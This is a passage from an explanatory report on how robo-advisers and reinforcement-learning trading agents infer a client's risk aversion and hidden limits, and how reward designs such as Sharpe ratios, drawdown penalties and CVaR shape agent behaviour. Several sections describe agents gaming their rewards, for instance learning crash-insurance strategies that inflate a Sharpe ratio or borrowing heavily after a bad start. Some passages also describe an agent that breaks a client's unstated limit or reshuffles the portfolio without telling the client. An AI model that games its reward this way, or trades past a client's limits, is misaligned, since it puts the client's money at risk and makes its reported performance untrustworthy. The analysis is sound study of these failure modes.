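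A third possible explanation for the 65% holding is a limit. A client with a risk aversion of 2 and a forecast of 5% would like to hold about 98% in shares, but if they keep 35% in cash for tuition fees, they also hold 65%. This client can be distinguished from one with a risk aversion of 3.0 only when conditions change. If everyone's forecast rose to 6%, the client with a risk aversion of 3.0 would move to 78%, while the one with tuition to pay would stay at 65%. An agent therefore needs to see the same client choose several times, in different conditions.

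### Learning from repeated choices

Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, designed a robo-adviser that does this. Each month it either picks a portfolio itself or asks the client to pick one. It converts each of the client's picks into a figure for risk aversion, much as above, and keeps a separate running average for markets with low, medium and high volatility:

new estimate = old estimate + (latest figure − old estimate) ÷ n

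Here n is the number of picks the client has made in that kind of market. After a set number of picks, the adviser stops asking the client and chooses alone.

Alsabah and colleagues proved that 1 + 4v ÷ (δ × d²) picks are always enough, where v is the variance of the client's mistakes, d is the smallest difference in risk aversion that the adviser must detect, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With the values in their simulation, the formula gives about 12,400 picks in each kind of market for the adviser to be 90% sure about a client in the middle of the range. But in the simulation, five picks were enough for the adviser to perform, within two years, almost as well as one that had known the client's preferences from the start.

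The gap is so large partly because the proof covers the worst case, and partly because a small error in risk aversion does the client little harm on average. After five picks, the estimate of that client's risk aversion would typically be off by about 0.8. In a medium-volatility market, the adviser might then hold 35% or 48% in shares when the ideal was 41%. The client would hardly notice the difference in a normal year, but at 48%, someone who must never hold more than 45% would be over their limit.

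The method also assumes that the adviser knows the true odds in each market and that the client is right on average. Averaging the client's choices cancels out random mistakes, but not a mistaken belief that the client holds every month, such as that a crash is coming.

In *Personalized Robo-Advising*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) worked out how often a robo-adviser should consult its client. Their adviser observes market returns and the state of the economy, and the client reports a level of risk aversion at each meeting. Between meetings, the adviser adjusts the last reported figure for the client's age and the economy, but it doesn't learn of changes in the client's personal circumstances until they next meet. More frequent meetings would reveal these changes sooner. However, recent returns influence what clients report, and a client who has just had a bad month will exaggerate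 their caution. Longer gaps between meetings reduce this bias because good and bad months partly cancel out.

The three proved that, when both problems are present, a single interval between meetings minimises the error in their approximation. This interval is longer for clients who react strongly to the market and shorter for those whose circumstances change often. In one set of their illustrative values, a client has a 5% chance each month of a personal change and overstates their risk aversion by about 26% after a month one standard deviation worse than expected. By their formula, the average error in estimated risk tolerance is then about 18% with monthly or yearly meetings and about 12% with a meeting every four months.

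This is an argument against asking too often how a client feels about risk. It doesn't apply to asking about facts such as the date of a house purchase, which stays the same when the market falls.

Newer designs require less effort from the client. In *PreFER* (Wang, 2026), the client only scores each piece of advice, and the software treats the score as the probability that the client would accept it. Wang shows that the adviser can identify the client's current risk aversion after enough rounds, even if the scores are noisy, for one standard type of preference. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) also relies on repeated visits, but it estimates a whole utility function, which describes how much the client values each level of wealth.

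### Inverse optimisation and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse optimisation needs no questions at all, because it learns from the portfolios that a client already holds. Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, used pairs of inputs: market prices up to a given date, and the portfolio held on that date. They estimated risk tolerance, r, which is 1 ÷ g in the rule above. For each new pair, their method picks the r that minimises

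½ × (r − previous r)² + (λ ÷ √t) × (distance between the actual portfolio and the best one for r)²

The first term keeps the estimate near its old value, and the second pulls it towards the latest portfolio. The constant λ sets the speed of learning. Because t counts the pairs so far, later portfolios move the estimate less.

Yu and colleagues first tested this on nine portfolios run by a reinforcement-learning program with target returns of 10%, 20% or 30% a year. Higher targets generally produced higher estimates of risk tolerance, as they should. But three of the nine estimates swung sharply around March 2020, and portfolios with more assets tended to get lower estimates, which Yu and colleagues believe happened mainly for numerical reasons. They then tested seven mutual funds, whose ranking by estimated risk tolerance mostly matched their ranking by beta, a standard measure of how strongly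 a fund moves with the market.

Two of those funds track the S&P 500, yet their estimated tolerance varied between 0.2 and 0.5. An index tracker follows the same rule every year and has no attitude to risk that could change. The estimates most likely varied because the method calculates expected returns from past prices, so a change in average past returns looks like a change in the investor. This is the same problem as with the 5% and 3% forecasts, but in real data.

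Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward, a number to be maximised, that would explain a whole sequence of decisions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the common maximum-entropy version, which assumes that the probability of a sequence is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. Sequences with higher rewards are therefore more likely, but people can still make mistakes. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which for an investor might include return, volatility and cash held. To fit the weights, the method repeatedly compares how much of each feature appears in the client's decisions with how much the current weights predict, and adjusts that feature's weight in proportion to the difference.

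*G-Learner and GIRL* (2020) adapts inverse reinforcement learning to investors. Its inputs include a client's deposits and withdrawals as well as their holdings and trades. This makes it more promising for inferring liquidity needs, because a client who withdraws $9,000 every September probably needs that cash, and a list of holdings would not show the withdrawals. But learning from trades without seeing the rewards is harder and less well-posed than ordinary reinforcement learning, according to *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018).

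A reward is also the wrong form for some limits. An agent that learns only rewards would treat a client who keeps cash for tuition as one who enjoys holding cash. It would invest that cash if the expected return were high enough, leaving the client unable to pay the university.

### Inferring constraints

A constraint is a condition the agent must meet, however much reward it gives up by doing so. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for inferring constraints from behaviour. Given a reward, a model of the environment and a set of demonstrations, the method finds the constraint that would make those demonstrations most likely. This constraint rules out as much as possible of what a reward-seeker would be expected to do, without ruling out anything the demonstrator did.

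Suppose an agent predicts that a client without limits would choose a mix of shares and bonds in 59.9% of months, shares alone in 40%, and perpetual futures in 0.1%. The client chooses the mix 12 months in a row. A ban on holding only shares would make this record (1 ÷ 0.6)¹², or about 460, times more likely, so the method would infer that ban. It would then search for further bans one at a time, stopping when the next one improved the fit by less than a set threshold.

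Scobee and Sastry tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. It detected the obstacle but also inferred three bans that didn't exist. In a simulated grid, false bans were common when there were fewer than ten demonstrations and the threshold was low. Many investors make fewer than ten deliberate decisions a year. The method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, so it could never infer that a client objects to tobacco if they had once bought a tobacco fund by accident.

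Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of possible bans with a neural network that scores each action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Their method trains a second agent to earn as much reward as it can within the constraints learned so far, then raises the network's scores for the expert's actions and lowers them for the second agent's. It repeats these steps, using a penalty to discourage unnecessary bans.

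In simulations, robots trained this way performed about as well as the expert. The learned constraints also worked when Anwar and colleagues transferred them to two different robots. Two other methods avoided every violation after the transfer, but their constraints were so restrictive that the robots received less reward than robots with no constraints. A financial agent would fail in the same way if it avoided risk by keeping every client in cash.

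Two of the method's assumptions fit investing poorly. The mathematics is exact only when actions have predictable results, but the results of trades are unpredictable. The method also requires each constraint to depend only on the current situation and action, whereas a drawdown limit depends on an earlier peak. A designer could include that peak in the agent's description of the current situation, if they thought to. *ILCL* (2025) addresses constraints that depend on what happens over time and tests whether they carry over to new environments. For an investor, such a constraint might be "keep $45,000 in cash until the purchase, then invest freely".

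*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a method meant to balance caution against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes software that learns only from safe demonstrations. It makes small changes to an expert's actions and predicts the results with a learned model. If a changed version would have earned a higher reward, the software infers that some constraint stopped the expert from choosing it. Across five simulated robot tasks, this cut violations by 35% to 97% compared with the leading earlier method, which also needs examples that may break the constraint.

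The inference is sound if the expert always makes the best permitted choice, but few investors do. A client who never bought a cheap index fund may not have heard of it, yet the agent would infer a rule against buying it. The agent could also mistake an adviser's habits for the client's limits, since Foerster and colleagues found that Canadian clients' portfolios depended heavily on who advised them.

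All these methods also normally require a known reward, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Researchers therefore usually fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains whatever behaviour the reward does not. This is reasonable for a robot that has to reach a door, but an investor's reward includes the risk aversion and forecasts that the agent was trying to discover. If the client in the example above is more cautious than the agent assumed, the inferred ban on holding only shares is false.

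### Limits that leave no trace

The same client may also have a firm rule against perpetual futures. But the agent expected them to choose futures in only one month in 1,000, so assuming a ban makes their 12 choices only about 1% more likely, too little to pass any sensible threshold. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, the algorithm likewise missed a forbidden diagonal move because hardly anyone would have made it anyway.

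Zhang and colleagues' mathematics shows why this happens. Each constraint has a multiplier, which measures how much the client could gain if the limit were slightly looser. When the client stays well inside the limit, the multiplier is zero, and they behave as they would without it. More data of the same kind doesn't help the agent find the limit. If a client has held 20% in shares for ten years, the agent can't tell whether their limit is 25% or 73%, or whether they have one.

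A client's history can show only that their limit was at least a certain level. A client who sat through a 20% drawdown without selling or missing a payment could bear at least that much at the time, but whether they could bear 30% is a guess. This is a serious problem for an agent with more freedom than its client ever used, because it can choose investments and levels of borrowing that the client's record doesn't cover.

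The limit may also be newer than the choices the agent learns from. If the house buyer decided to buy only last month, they made their earlier investments without the deposit in mind. An agent could infer their old preferences perfectly from those investments and still lose the deposit.

### What bank records can show

Bank records can reveal needs that a client's investments do not. Capponi and colleagues noted in 2019 that robo-advisers had begun to offer current accounts, direct deposit of pay and automatic bill payment, and that data from these services could improve their recommendations.

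Regular commitments are the easiest to find. A client who pays $1,800 in rent on the first of each month needs $5,400 to cover rent for three months without pay. Tuition payments of $9,000 in two successive Septembers suggest another next September, although the student may have graduated. Savings for a house deposit are harder to identify. The records might show $1,500 going into savings every month for 30 months, for a total of $45,000, and then a payment to a mortgage broker. The agent would have a good idea of the amount and the purpose, but not of when the client will need the money.

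As an invented but plausible example, suppose 100 of 1,000 clients plan to buy a home within two years. Half of them leave a clear trail like this one, and so do 2% of the other 900, perhaps because they are remortgaging. The agent would flag 68 clients, of whom 50, or 74%, plan to buy. The other 50 buyers would be among the 932 clients it did not flag. A trail is therefore a good reason to raise the subject with a client, but if the agent finds none, the chance that the client plans to buy only falls from 10% to about 5%.

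Some home buyers' accounts show no saving for the purchase because the money is a gift from their parents or because they save at another bank. Account names can also mislead the agent, since a savings account named "house" may be for a new roof. These errors do little harm if the agent checks its guess with the client, and much more if it rearranges the portfolio without telling them.

Reading a client's bank records is a serious intrusion on their privacy. The records that show a mortgage broker's fee also show medical bills, political donations and payments to a divorce lawyer, and a joint account includes the spending of a partner who may never have agreed to share it. A firm that knows someone is about to buy a home may also want to sell them a mortgage. Much of this exposure is avoidable, because an agent that protects a deposit needs only an amount and a date. Separate software could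 extract those two facts, show them to the client for correction, and pass nothing else to the agent. European data protection law already requires firms to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. For a client with one planned purchase, asking directly would be simpler and far less intrusive. Bank records are most useful for finding what clients forget to mention, such as an annual insurance bill.

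### Choices that mislead

An agent can also misinterpret choices that it observes accurately. In each row of the table, the agent assumes an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 16%, but is missing one fact.

| What the agent sees | What it misses | Risk aversion it infers | Risk aversion with the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% in shares | The client chose 60%, and prices rose | 2.8 | 3.3 |
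| A cut to 20% in shares during a crash | Volatility has risen to 40% | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 65% of a $60,000 account in shares | A $240,000 pension, all in bonds | 3.0 | 15.0 |

The first row shows inertia: the client did nothing, but rising prices made them look more willing to take risks. Defaults have a similar effect. Wealthfront's clients who ignored its messages in 2018 ended up with a risk parity fund, and an agent reading their accounts later could have concluded that they wanted one. The problem grows once an agent manages the money, because the holdings then reflect its own decisions. If it keeps learning from those holdings, it will confirm whatever it first assumed.

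Panic selling may show that a client has reached their limit, but as the second row shows, a sale can also be a sensible response to a more dangerous market, even by someone with a high tolerance for risk. Capponi and colleagues suggest encouraging clients to hold the same mix through recessions. In their ten-year simulation, investors who cut their share in equities from 60% to 42% in each recession earned 74% in total on average, compared with 88% for those who stayed at 60%. Either way, investors lost more than about 12% in only one case in 100. Holding the same mix is good advice for someone with ten years to wait. But a client who sells because they have lost their job, or because a deposit is due, produces the same trading record as one who panics, and needs the opposite response.

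Accounts at other firms can change the estimate the most. In the third row, the client's $39,000 in shares is only 13% of their total investments. If the pension held only shares instead, shares would make up 93% of the total, and the client's risk aversion would be 2.1. The agent would infer a risk aversion of 3.0 in both cases.

Choices made in a small account can also mislead an agent. Suppose the house buyer had spent a year trading memecoins in an agent account with $1,500 they could afford to lose, buying after every fall and never selling in a panic. They then added another $60,000 and typed "grow this". An agent using any method that learns from past choices would have a year of consistent evidence that this client likes risk, but none of it would apply to the new money.

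## Reward design in trading agents

The methods above infer a reward from a client's past behaviour. Most developers of trading agents instead write the reward themselves, as a formula for profit or risk-adjusted profit, and train the agent to maximise it. This gives the agent an incentive to respect only those limits that affect the formula's result.

### How a trading agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. A complete run of steps is called an episode. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward.

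Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, trained agents to divide an account between cash and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The state consists of 13 numbers, updated daily. Nine describe the market, such as recent returns and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. Four describe the account: its cash, current holding, profit so far and drawdown. The action is a number from −1 to 1, where 1 puts the whole account in the fund and a negative number bets against it. In the simplest version, the reward is the account's growth on a log scale:

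r = ln(next value ÷ current value)

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the log of the ratio of the account's final value to its opening value. The agent therefore maximises growth, and how the account's value moved in between makes no difference. None of the 13 numbers describes the client.

If the reward were profit in dollars, a fall from $46,000 to $44,000 would reduce it by the same amount as a fall from $60,000 to $58,000, although only the first would make the house buyer lose the house. The log version gives the first fall somewhat more weight (4.4 points against 3.4), but it has no separate term for the $45,000 limit, so the agent will break the limit for any expected gain, however small.

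Duong and Huynh trained on prices from 2010 to 2017 and tested on 2020 to 2022. With PPO, a standard training algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, the agent rewarded for growth learned to buy the fund and hold it. Its drawdown in the test period was 34.1%, the same as the fund's. A house buyer who invested at the peak would have been left with about $39,500. The algorithm had worked properly. Shares rose for most of the training period, so staying fully invested maximised growth.

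### The differential Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the obvious alternative to profit, but it describes a whole history, and an agent needs a reward at every step. In 1998 Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, used a version that measures how much each new return changes the ratio. It keeps a moving average of returns, A, and one of squared returns, B. After each return R, both move a small step η towards the latest figure:

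new A = A + η × (R − A)

new B = B + η × (R² − B)

The reward for that step is the differential Sharpe ratio:

D = [B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)] ÷ (B − A²)^(3/2)

Suppose monthly returns have averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 4%, so that A is 0.01 and B is 0.0017. A 4% gain then earns a reward of 0.80, a 4% loss earns −1.32, and a 34% loss earns −18.2. The reward peaks at a return of 17% and then declines, so a 34% gain earns the same reward as a return of zero. Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021) chose a different risk-adjusted reward for this reason.

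Moody and Saffell tested their agents on monthly data from 1970 to 1994, retraining them each year on only the previous 20 years. The agents could invest fully in the S&P 500, stay out of it, or bet against it. A majority vote of 30 agents achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, against 0.34 for holding the index, and avoided most of the losses of 1974 and 1987. This is evidence that a risk-adjusted reward can reduce losses in years the agent has not seen.

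Rewarding an agent for its Sharpe ratio doesn't give the client a risk limit, though. In the first section's example, an account with 60% in a fund and the rest in Treasury bills has the same Sharpe ratio as one with 100% in the fund. An agent trained on the ratio gets no extra reward for choosing the smaller holding, even though the house buyer's deposit depends on that choice. The period over which the developer calculates the ratio matters too. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* found that paying managers on a short-horizon Sharpe ratio substantially hurts investors whose horizon is even a little longer.

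### Selling insurance against a crash

An agent can also easily get a high Sharpe ratio without skill. For example, a strategy might earn 1% in 99 months out of 100 and lose 40% in the other one. The chance that a three-year history contains no loss is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. Such a history has 36 identical gains, so its standard deviation is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite. In the long run, the strategy earns an average of 0.59% a month with a standard deviation of 4.1%, which is an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 if cash earns nothing.

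Over 14 months, the house buyer would have a 13% chance of at least one such loss. One would leave the buyer with about $41,000, even if the other 13 months went well. An agent trained on a history that happened to contain no such loss would pick this strategy over almost anything else, even if nobody intended it, because training favors whatever scored best.

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, used real prices to show how good the results of selling put options can look. His hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, starts with $10 million and regularly sells put options on the S&P 500, which pay the buyer if the index falls more than about 7% below its level at the time of sale. From 1992 to 1999, the fund would have returned 2,721%, against 367% for the index, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.94 against 0.98. It would have lost money in only six of the 96 months.

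The fund lost 31.5% in August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, while the index lost 14%. By the end of November it had made the money back, and it finished the year up 87%. A client who needed cash in September would have had to withdraw it before the recovery, so the annual return doesn't reflect that client's experience.

Banning options would not solve the problem, because a fund can reproduce a put sale without them. Lo's second hypothetical fund does this by borrowing to buy more of a share as its price falls. In one week, the price dropped from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund's holding grew more than fivefold. The list of trades would look like that of an investor buying on dips.

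Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out the best possible strategy of this kind for a manager with no skill. In one example, an index has an expected return of 15%, volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. Selling a particular mix of options on it raises the ratio to 0.74. But if the index fell 34% by the end of the year, the house buyer's $60,000 would shrink to less than $6,000 with that mix, by the paper's formulas, compared with $39,600 from simply holding the index.

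They also found that a manager who has started badly can best raise the Sharpe ratio by borrowing heavily for the rest of the period. The state Duong and Huynh give their agent includes profit so far, so an agent with that information and a reward based on the whole episode's Sharpe ratio could learn to do the same. It would then take the most risk when the house buyer was closest to losing the deposit.

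High Sharpe ratios have misled institutions as well. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in a hedge fund that claimed the highest ratio in the industry and had apparently been selling puts, according to press reports that Goetzmann and colleagues cite.

### A score that is harder to manipulate

In 2007 the same four economists published a remedy in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula, which in the notation of the previous section is:

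Θ = 1 ÷ [(1 − g) × Δt] × ln(average of [(1 + R) ÷ (1 + F)]^(1 − g))

Here R is the return in each period, F is the interest on cash, Δt is the length of a period in years, and g is risk aversion, usually between 2 and 4. The score is the guaranteed annual return, on top of interest, that the client would value as much as the risky strategy. Borrowing more doesn't raise the score by itself. Each period counts separately, so an agent gains nothing by changing its risk just because it started well or badly, and a developer could use each period's term as a reward.

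Unlike the Sharpe ratio, the measure depends on the client's risk aversion. If cash again earns nothing and the insurance strategy loses exactly once in 100 months, the score is 3.8% a year for a client with a risk aversion of 2, 1.0% for a client at 3, and −2.9% for a client at 4, who would be better off in cash.

For a three-year history without a loss, however, the score is 11.9% whatever the client's risk aversion. No formula can penalise a crash that is missing from the data. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* confirms that the measure penalises tail risk, the risk of rare, extreme losses. But an agent will learn to avoid such losses only if some of its training episodes contain them.

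### Drawdown penalties

Many developers leave the growth reward in place and subtract something for drawdown:

r = ln(next value ÷ current value) − λ × (peak − current value) ÷ peak

The weight λ on the drawdown penalty sets how much growth the agent should give up to avoid a drawdown. If the penalty depends on the current size of the drawdown, it applies every day until the account recovers, even for losses the agent can no longer undo. Duong and Huynh's method therefore penalises only increases in drawdown. It starts with λ at 0.05 and raises it to at most 0.125 when the VIX is unusually high.

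These weights are small. At 0.05, a fall of 34% from the peak lowers the agent's reward by 0.416 through lost growth and by another 0.017 through the penalty. The penalty makes the loss of reward from a crash about 4% larger, or about 10% larger at the maximum weight. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) penalizes drawdown much more heavily. Its reward function squares the drawdown, and with the weights printed in the paper, one day at a 10% drawdown subtracts as much reward as a gain of ten times the opening balance adds.

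A client might say "never lose more than a quarter", but wouldn't know what λ to choose. An agent will also accept the penalty when the expected gain is large enough. Drawdown is the wrong quantity for the house buyer, too. If the account grows to $80,000 and falls back to $60,000, the deposit is safe despite the 25% drawdown, whereas a 25% fall from the opening $60,000 leaves nothing to spare.

### Tail losses and average constraints

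A reward based on conditional value at risk (CVaR) targets the worst outcomes directly. In 2000 R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that makes CVaR convenient to minimise:

CVaR = the lowest value, over all c, of c + average(max(L − c, 0)) ÷ (1 − α)

L is the loss in each outcome and α is the confidence level, such as 95%. For the account with 100 outcomes in the first section, the best c is the value at risk of $4,500. Losses exceed it by $175 on average across all 100 outcomes. Dividing $175 by 0.05 gives $3,500, and adding that to $4,500 gives the same $8,000 as before. During training, the algorithm adjusts c and the policy together.

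CVaR comes closer than the other rewards to the house buyer's limit, because a developer who knew about the deposit could set the period to 14 months and aim for a CVaR of at most $15,000. Meeting that target still wouldn't guarantee the deposit, since some losses in the tail can be larger than the tail's average. CVaR also leaves out falls within the period and can't express a ban on tobacco shares.

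Tail risk is hard to build into a reward because there is little data on extreme losses. Lo calculated that it would take 475 years of history (0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²) to estimate a 5% annual probability with a standard error of one percentage point. Developers can simulate more years, but the agent then learns from the simulation's extreme losses, which may differ from the market's.

Constrained training replaces the price with a limit. The developer chooses a cost, such as an episode's largest drawdown, and a maximum for its average, d. The agent then maximises

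average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

The weight λ is now a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts after each batch of episodes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

If the limit is 15% and drawdowns in the latest batch averaged 22%, the penalty weight λ rises and the agent is penalized more heavily for risk. If they averaged 12%, λ falls. When training works, λ settles at a value that keeps the average drawdown at or below 15%, so nobody has to guess it in advance. The method can handle a limit on any quantity the developer can measure, such as cash available on a given date or money held in a forbidden asset.

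But a constraint on average drawdown protects an individual client only weakly, because each client gets only one outcome. Suppose a policy has a drawdown of 10% nine times in ten and 50% once in ten. Its average is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14%, which is within the 15% limit. One house buyer in ten could still be left with $30,000, even if the average across a firm's thousands of accounts is acceptable.

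A better cost would be 1 if the drawdown exceeds 25% and 0 otherwise, with a maximum average of 0.01. The same policy averages 0.1 and fails. A limit on CVaR would also reject the policy, because the average drawdown in its worst tenth of episodes is 50%. But breaches are rare under a fairly good policy, so the algorithm has few examples to learn from. Even a constraint that holds throughout training applies only to the training episodes, and λ no longer adjusts once the agent is trading.

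### Did drawdowns fall outside the training period?

Trading research is often weak on this question. *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) says that many studies omit realistic costs or test in limited settings. In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) built a currency-trading reward with 11 parts and found that adding penalties did not consistently improve performance. The full reward produced a 57% return, but all the results come from the data the agents trained on.

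Duong and Huynh used a separate test period, which included the 2020 crash. Their main results come from a single training run, but they also report averages over five runs with different random starting points.

| SPY, 2020 to 2022 | Return, main run | Largest drawdown, main run | Average largest drawdown, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, growth only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| SAC, growth only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 4.7% |
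| PPO, variance penalty | 13.6% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| PPO, drawdown penalty | 5.9% | 9.5% | 35.5% |
| PPO-HRAP | 27.6% | 18.5% | 18.8% |

The row for the drawdown penalty shows an apparent success in the main run, with a drawdown of 9.5%, but an apparent failure on average across five runs. These two figures can't both be right. The main run is one of the five, and the standard deviation of the five drawdowns is only 3.2 points, too small for one of them to be as far from the average as 9.5%. The figures for SAC, another standard algorithm, conflict in the same way. On two other funds, which track the Nasdaq-100 and the Dow Jones, the agent with the drawdown penalty just bought and held, with drawdowns of 36% and 37%. These results give little evidence that the penalty works by itself.

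PPO-HRAP, Duong and Huynh's own method, has consistent results, and it did reduce drawdown on data from outside the training period. But it changes more than the reward. A hand-written rule sets a target holding from the market's trend and the VIX, and the final holding is 60% the rule's target and 40% the agent's choice. Duong and Huynh report no results for the rule alone, so the learning may have contributed little.

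The review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) recommends comparing learned strategies with simple ones, including not trading. A client who put 54% in SPY and left the rest in cash would have had about the same drawdown as PPO-HRAP, but a much lower return, roughly 9.5%. PPO-HRAP also traded about 51 times the account's value in three years, or about $3 million for a $60,000 account. In a severe downturn, the rule targets a bet against the market worth 80% of the account. Many clients would object to that if asked. On the Nasdaq fund, the drawdown was 25.6%, which would have left a house buyer who started at the peak about $350 short of what they needed.

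Combining several measures in one reward can create new loopholes. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) proposes a reward that adds together return, a penalty for downside volatility and two terms that divide returns by beta, the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. Goetzmann and colleagues warned in 2002 that a manager can make a similar ratio as large as desired by reducing beta. A nearly all-cash account has a beta near zero, so it could get an enormous score if cash earns interest in the simulation.

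An agent can also learn the wrong trade-off from a reward that resembles the mandate. Developers sometimes penalise squared returns as a stand-in for variance, which also penalises steady gains. In *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning*, Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler error in simulated markets where today's return is related to tomorrow's conditions. That relationship affects the variance of final wealth, which the mandate limits, but a reward calculated one step at a time omits it. Correcting the reward brought agents 59% closer to the policy the mandate implied.

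More data did not make up for the error. With 64 times as many samples, the distance from the right policy fell from 1.44 to 0.16 under the corrected reward, but only from 1.50 to 0.59 under the ordinary one. Tavakoli and colleagues then tested a related correction on 432 months of American industry returns. This correction preserved the intended preference but did not improve investment performance, so a developer who judged rewards by backtest results would have had no reason to adopt it.

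### Language models trained on market rewards

Developers have begun to train language models in a similar way, often with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, software scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 reward models for forecasts, arguments and returns, in ways that do not depend on who owns the account. *Trading-R1* (2025) rewards a model in three stages for the structure of its investment case, its supporting statements and its trading decision. In *Alpha-R1* (2025), the model selects signals, software uses them to hold ten shares at a time for five days, and the reward is based on the return after costs. *AlphaPilot* (2026) rewards a model for finding signals that rank future returns correctly, and *FinSMART* (2026) uses market data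 to score a model's reading of financial sentiment. *FinWorld* (2025) trains a model first on financial reasoning questions and then in real or simulated markets.

Adding a client's limit to such a reward would need care, because GRPO compares answers only with each other. If every answer in a group puts more than 25% of the house buyer's account in equities and receives the same fixed penalty, subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty, and training favours whichever answer earned the most. A penalty that grows with the size of the breach avoids this. *Alpha-R1* also penalises the model for moving too far from its original version, as is common in such training, so some of the original model's assumptions about clients are likely to survive.

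A language model can also guide a conventional trading agent. In *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, Darmanin and Vella (2025) had a model write the overall strategy for agents that made the trades. The guided agents had better Sharpe ratios and smaller drawdowns than unguided ones. Smaller drawdowns help most clients, but a client's limit is a fixed amount, and an agent can have a smaller drawdown than another agent and still exceed it.

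### One policy for many clients

A developer can train one policy that takes the client's preferences as an extra input, which would be less expensive than training a separate agent for every client. *Eliciting ESG Preferences for Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Optimization* (2026) does this for environmental, social and governance goals. Each training episode uses a random set of weights for the goals, occasionally with all the weight on one of them, and the agent learns to act on whichever set it receives. The same design would work for risk aversion, with a reward that depends on how risk-averse the client is.

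The result depends on how accurate the agent's g is, and the previous section showed how badly an agent can misjudge it. Suppose the policy has learned the mean-variance rule from that section, with the same 5% excess return and 16% volatility. A client with a true risk aversion of 6 should hold 33% in shares. If the agent receives a g of 3, it holds 65%, and a 34% fall in shares costs a $60,000 account $13,300 instead of $6,600.

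The error costs the client an average of ½ × g × s² × (error in w)² in certain annual return, or about 0.8% a year in this case. If the agent is given a risk aversion of 12 instead, it holds 16% and the cost is 0.2%. Using half the client's true risk aversion therefore costs four times as much as using double, which is a reason to lean towards caution when the estimate is poor.

Even the right g would not protect the deposit. A developer might raise g to 7.8 to imitate the limit, but this brings the share in equities down to 25% only while volatility is 16%. In a calm market with 10% volatility, the same agent would hold 64% in equities, and a 50% fall in equities would leave $40,800.

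A better design would give the policy the amount the client needs and the date they need it, and train it on many episodes that vary both, with a heavy penalty for falling short. The agent could then learn to move into cash as a payment approached. A client who types "grow this" has given neither the amount nor the date, but the policy requires both as inputs, and entering "no payment due" would be a guess.

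## Choosing between asking, trading and holding back

An agent that doesn't know whether a payment is due can ask the client. But questions take the client's time, and few people want an agent that checks everything with them. The agent therefore has to weigh the burden of a question against the harm a wrong guess could do.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent can only estimate the probability, p, that an unstated limit exists, perhaps from bank records. Trading harms the client by L on average if there is a limit and benefits the client by B on average if there isn't. Asking imposes a burden of c, mostly on the client's time and patience.

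| Option | Average result |
|---|---|
| Trade without asking | (1 − p) × B − p × L |
| Hold back | 0 |
| Ask, and trade only if there is no limit | (1 − p) × B − c |

If the answer is reliable, asking is better than trading when p × L is more than c, and better than holding back when (1 − p) × B is more than c. The gain B doesn't affect the choice between asking and trading, because an agent that asks still gets the gain if there is no limit. A larger gain therefore doesn't justify trading without asking, provided the trade is still available when the client replies.

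For the house buyer, trading means putting all $60,000 in equities, and holding back means leaving it in cash. Suppose one in ten clients who type "grow this" has a similar deposit to pay, so p is 0.1. If equities earn 5% a year more than cash, B is $3,500 over 14 months. If returns are normally distributed with an annual volatility of 20%, the client has about an 8% chance of losing more than the $15,000 they can spare. If a failed purchase costs $50,000 in forfeited payments, fees and disruption, L is 8% of that, or $4,000. A question that takes a few minutes might cost $20.

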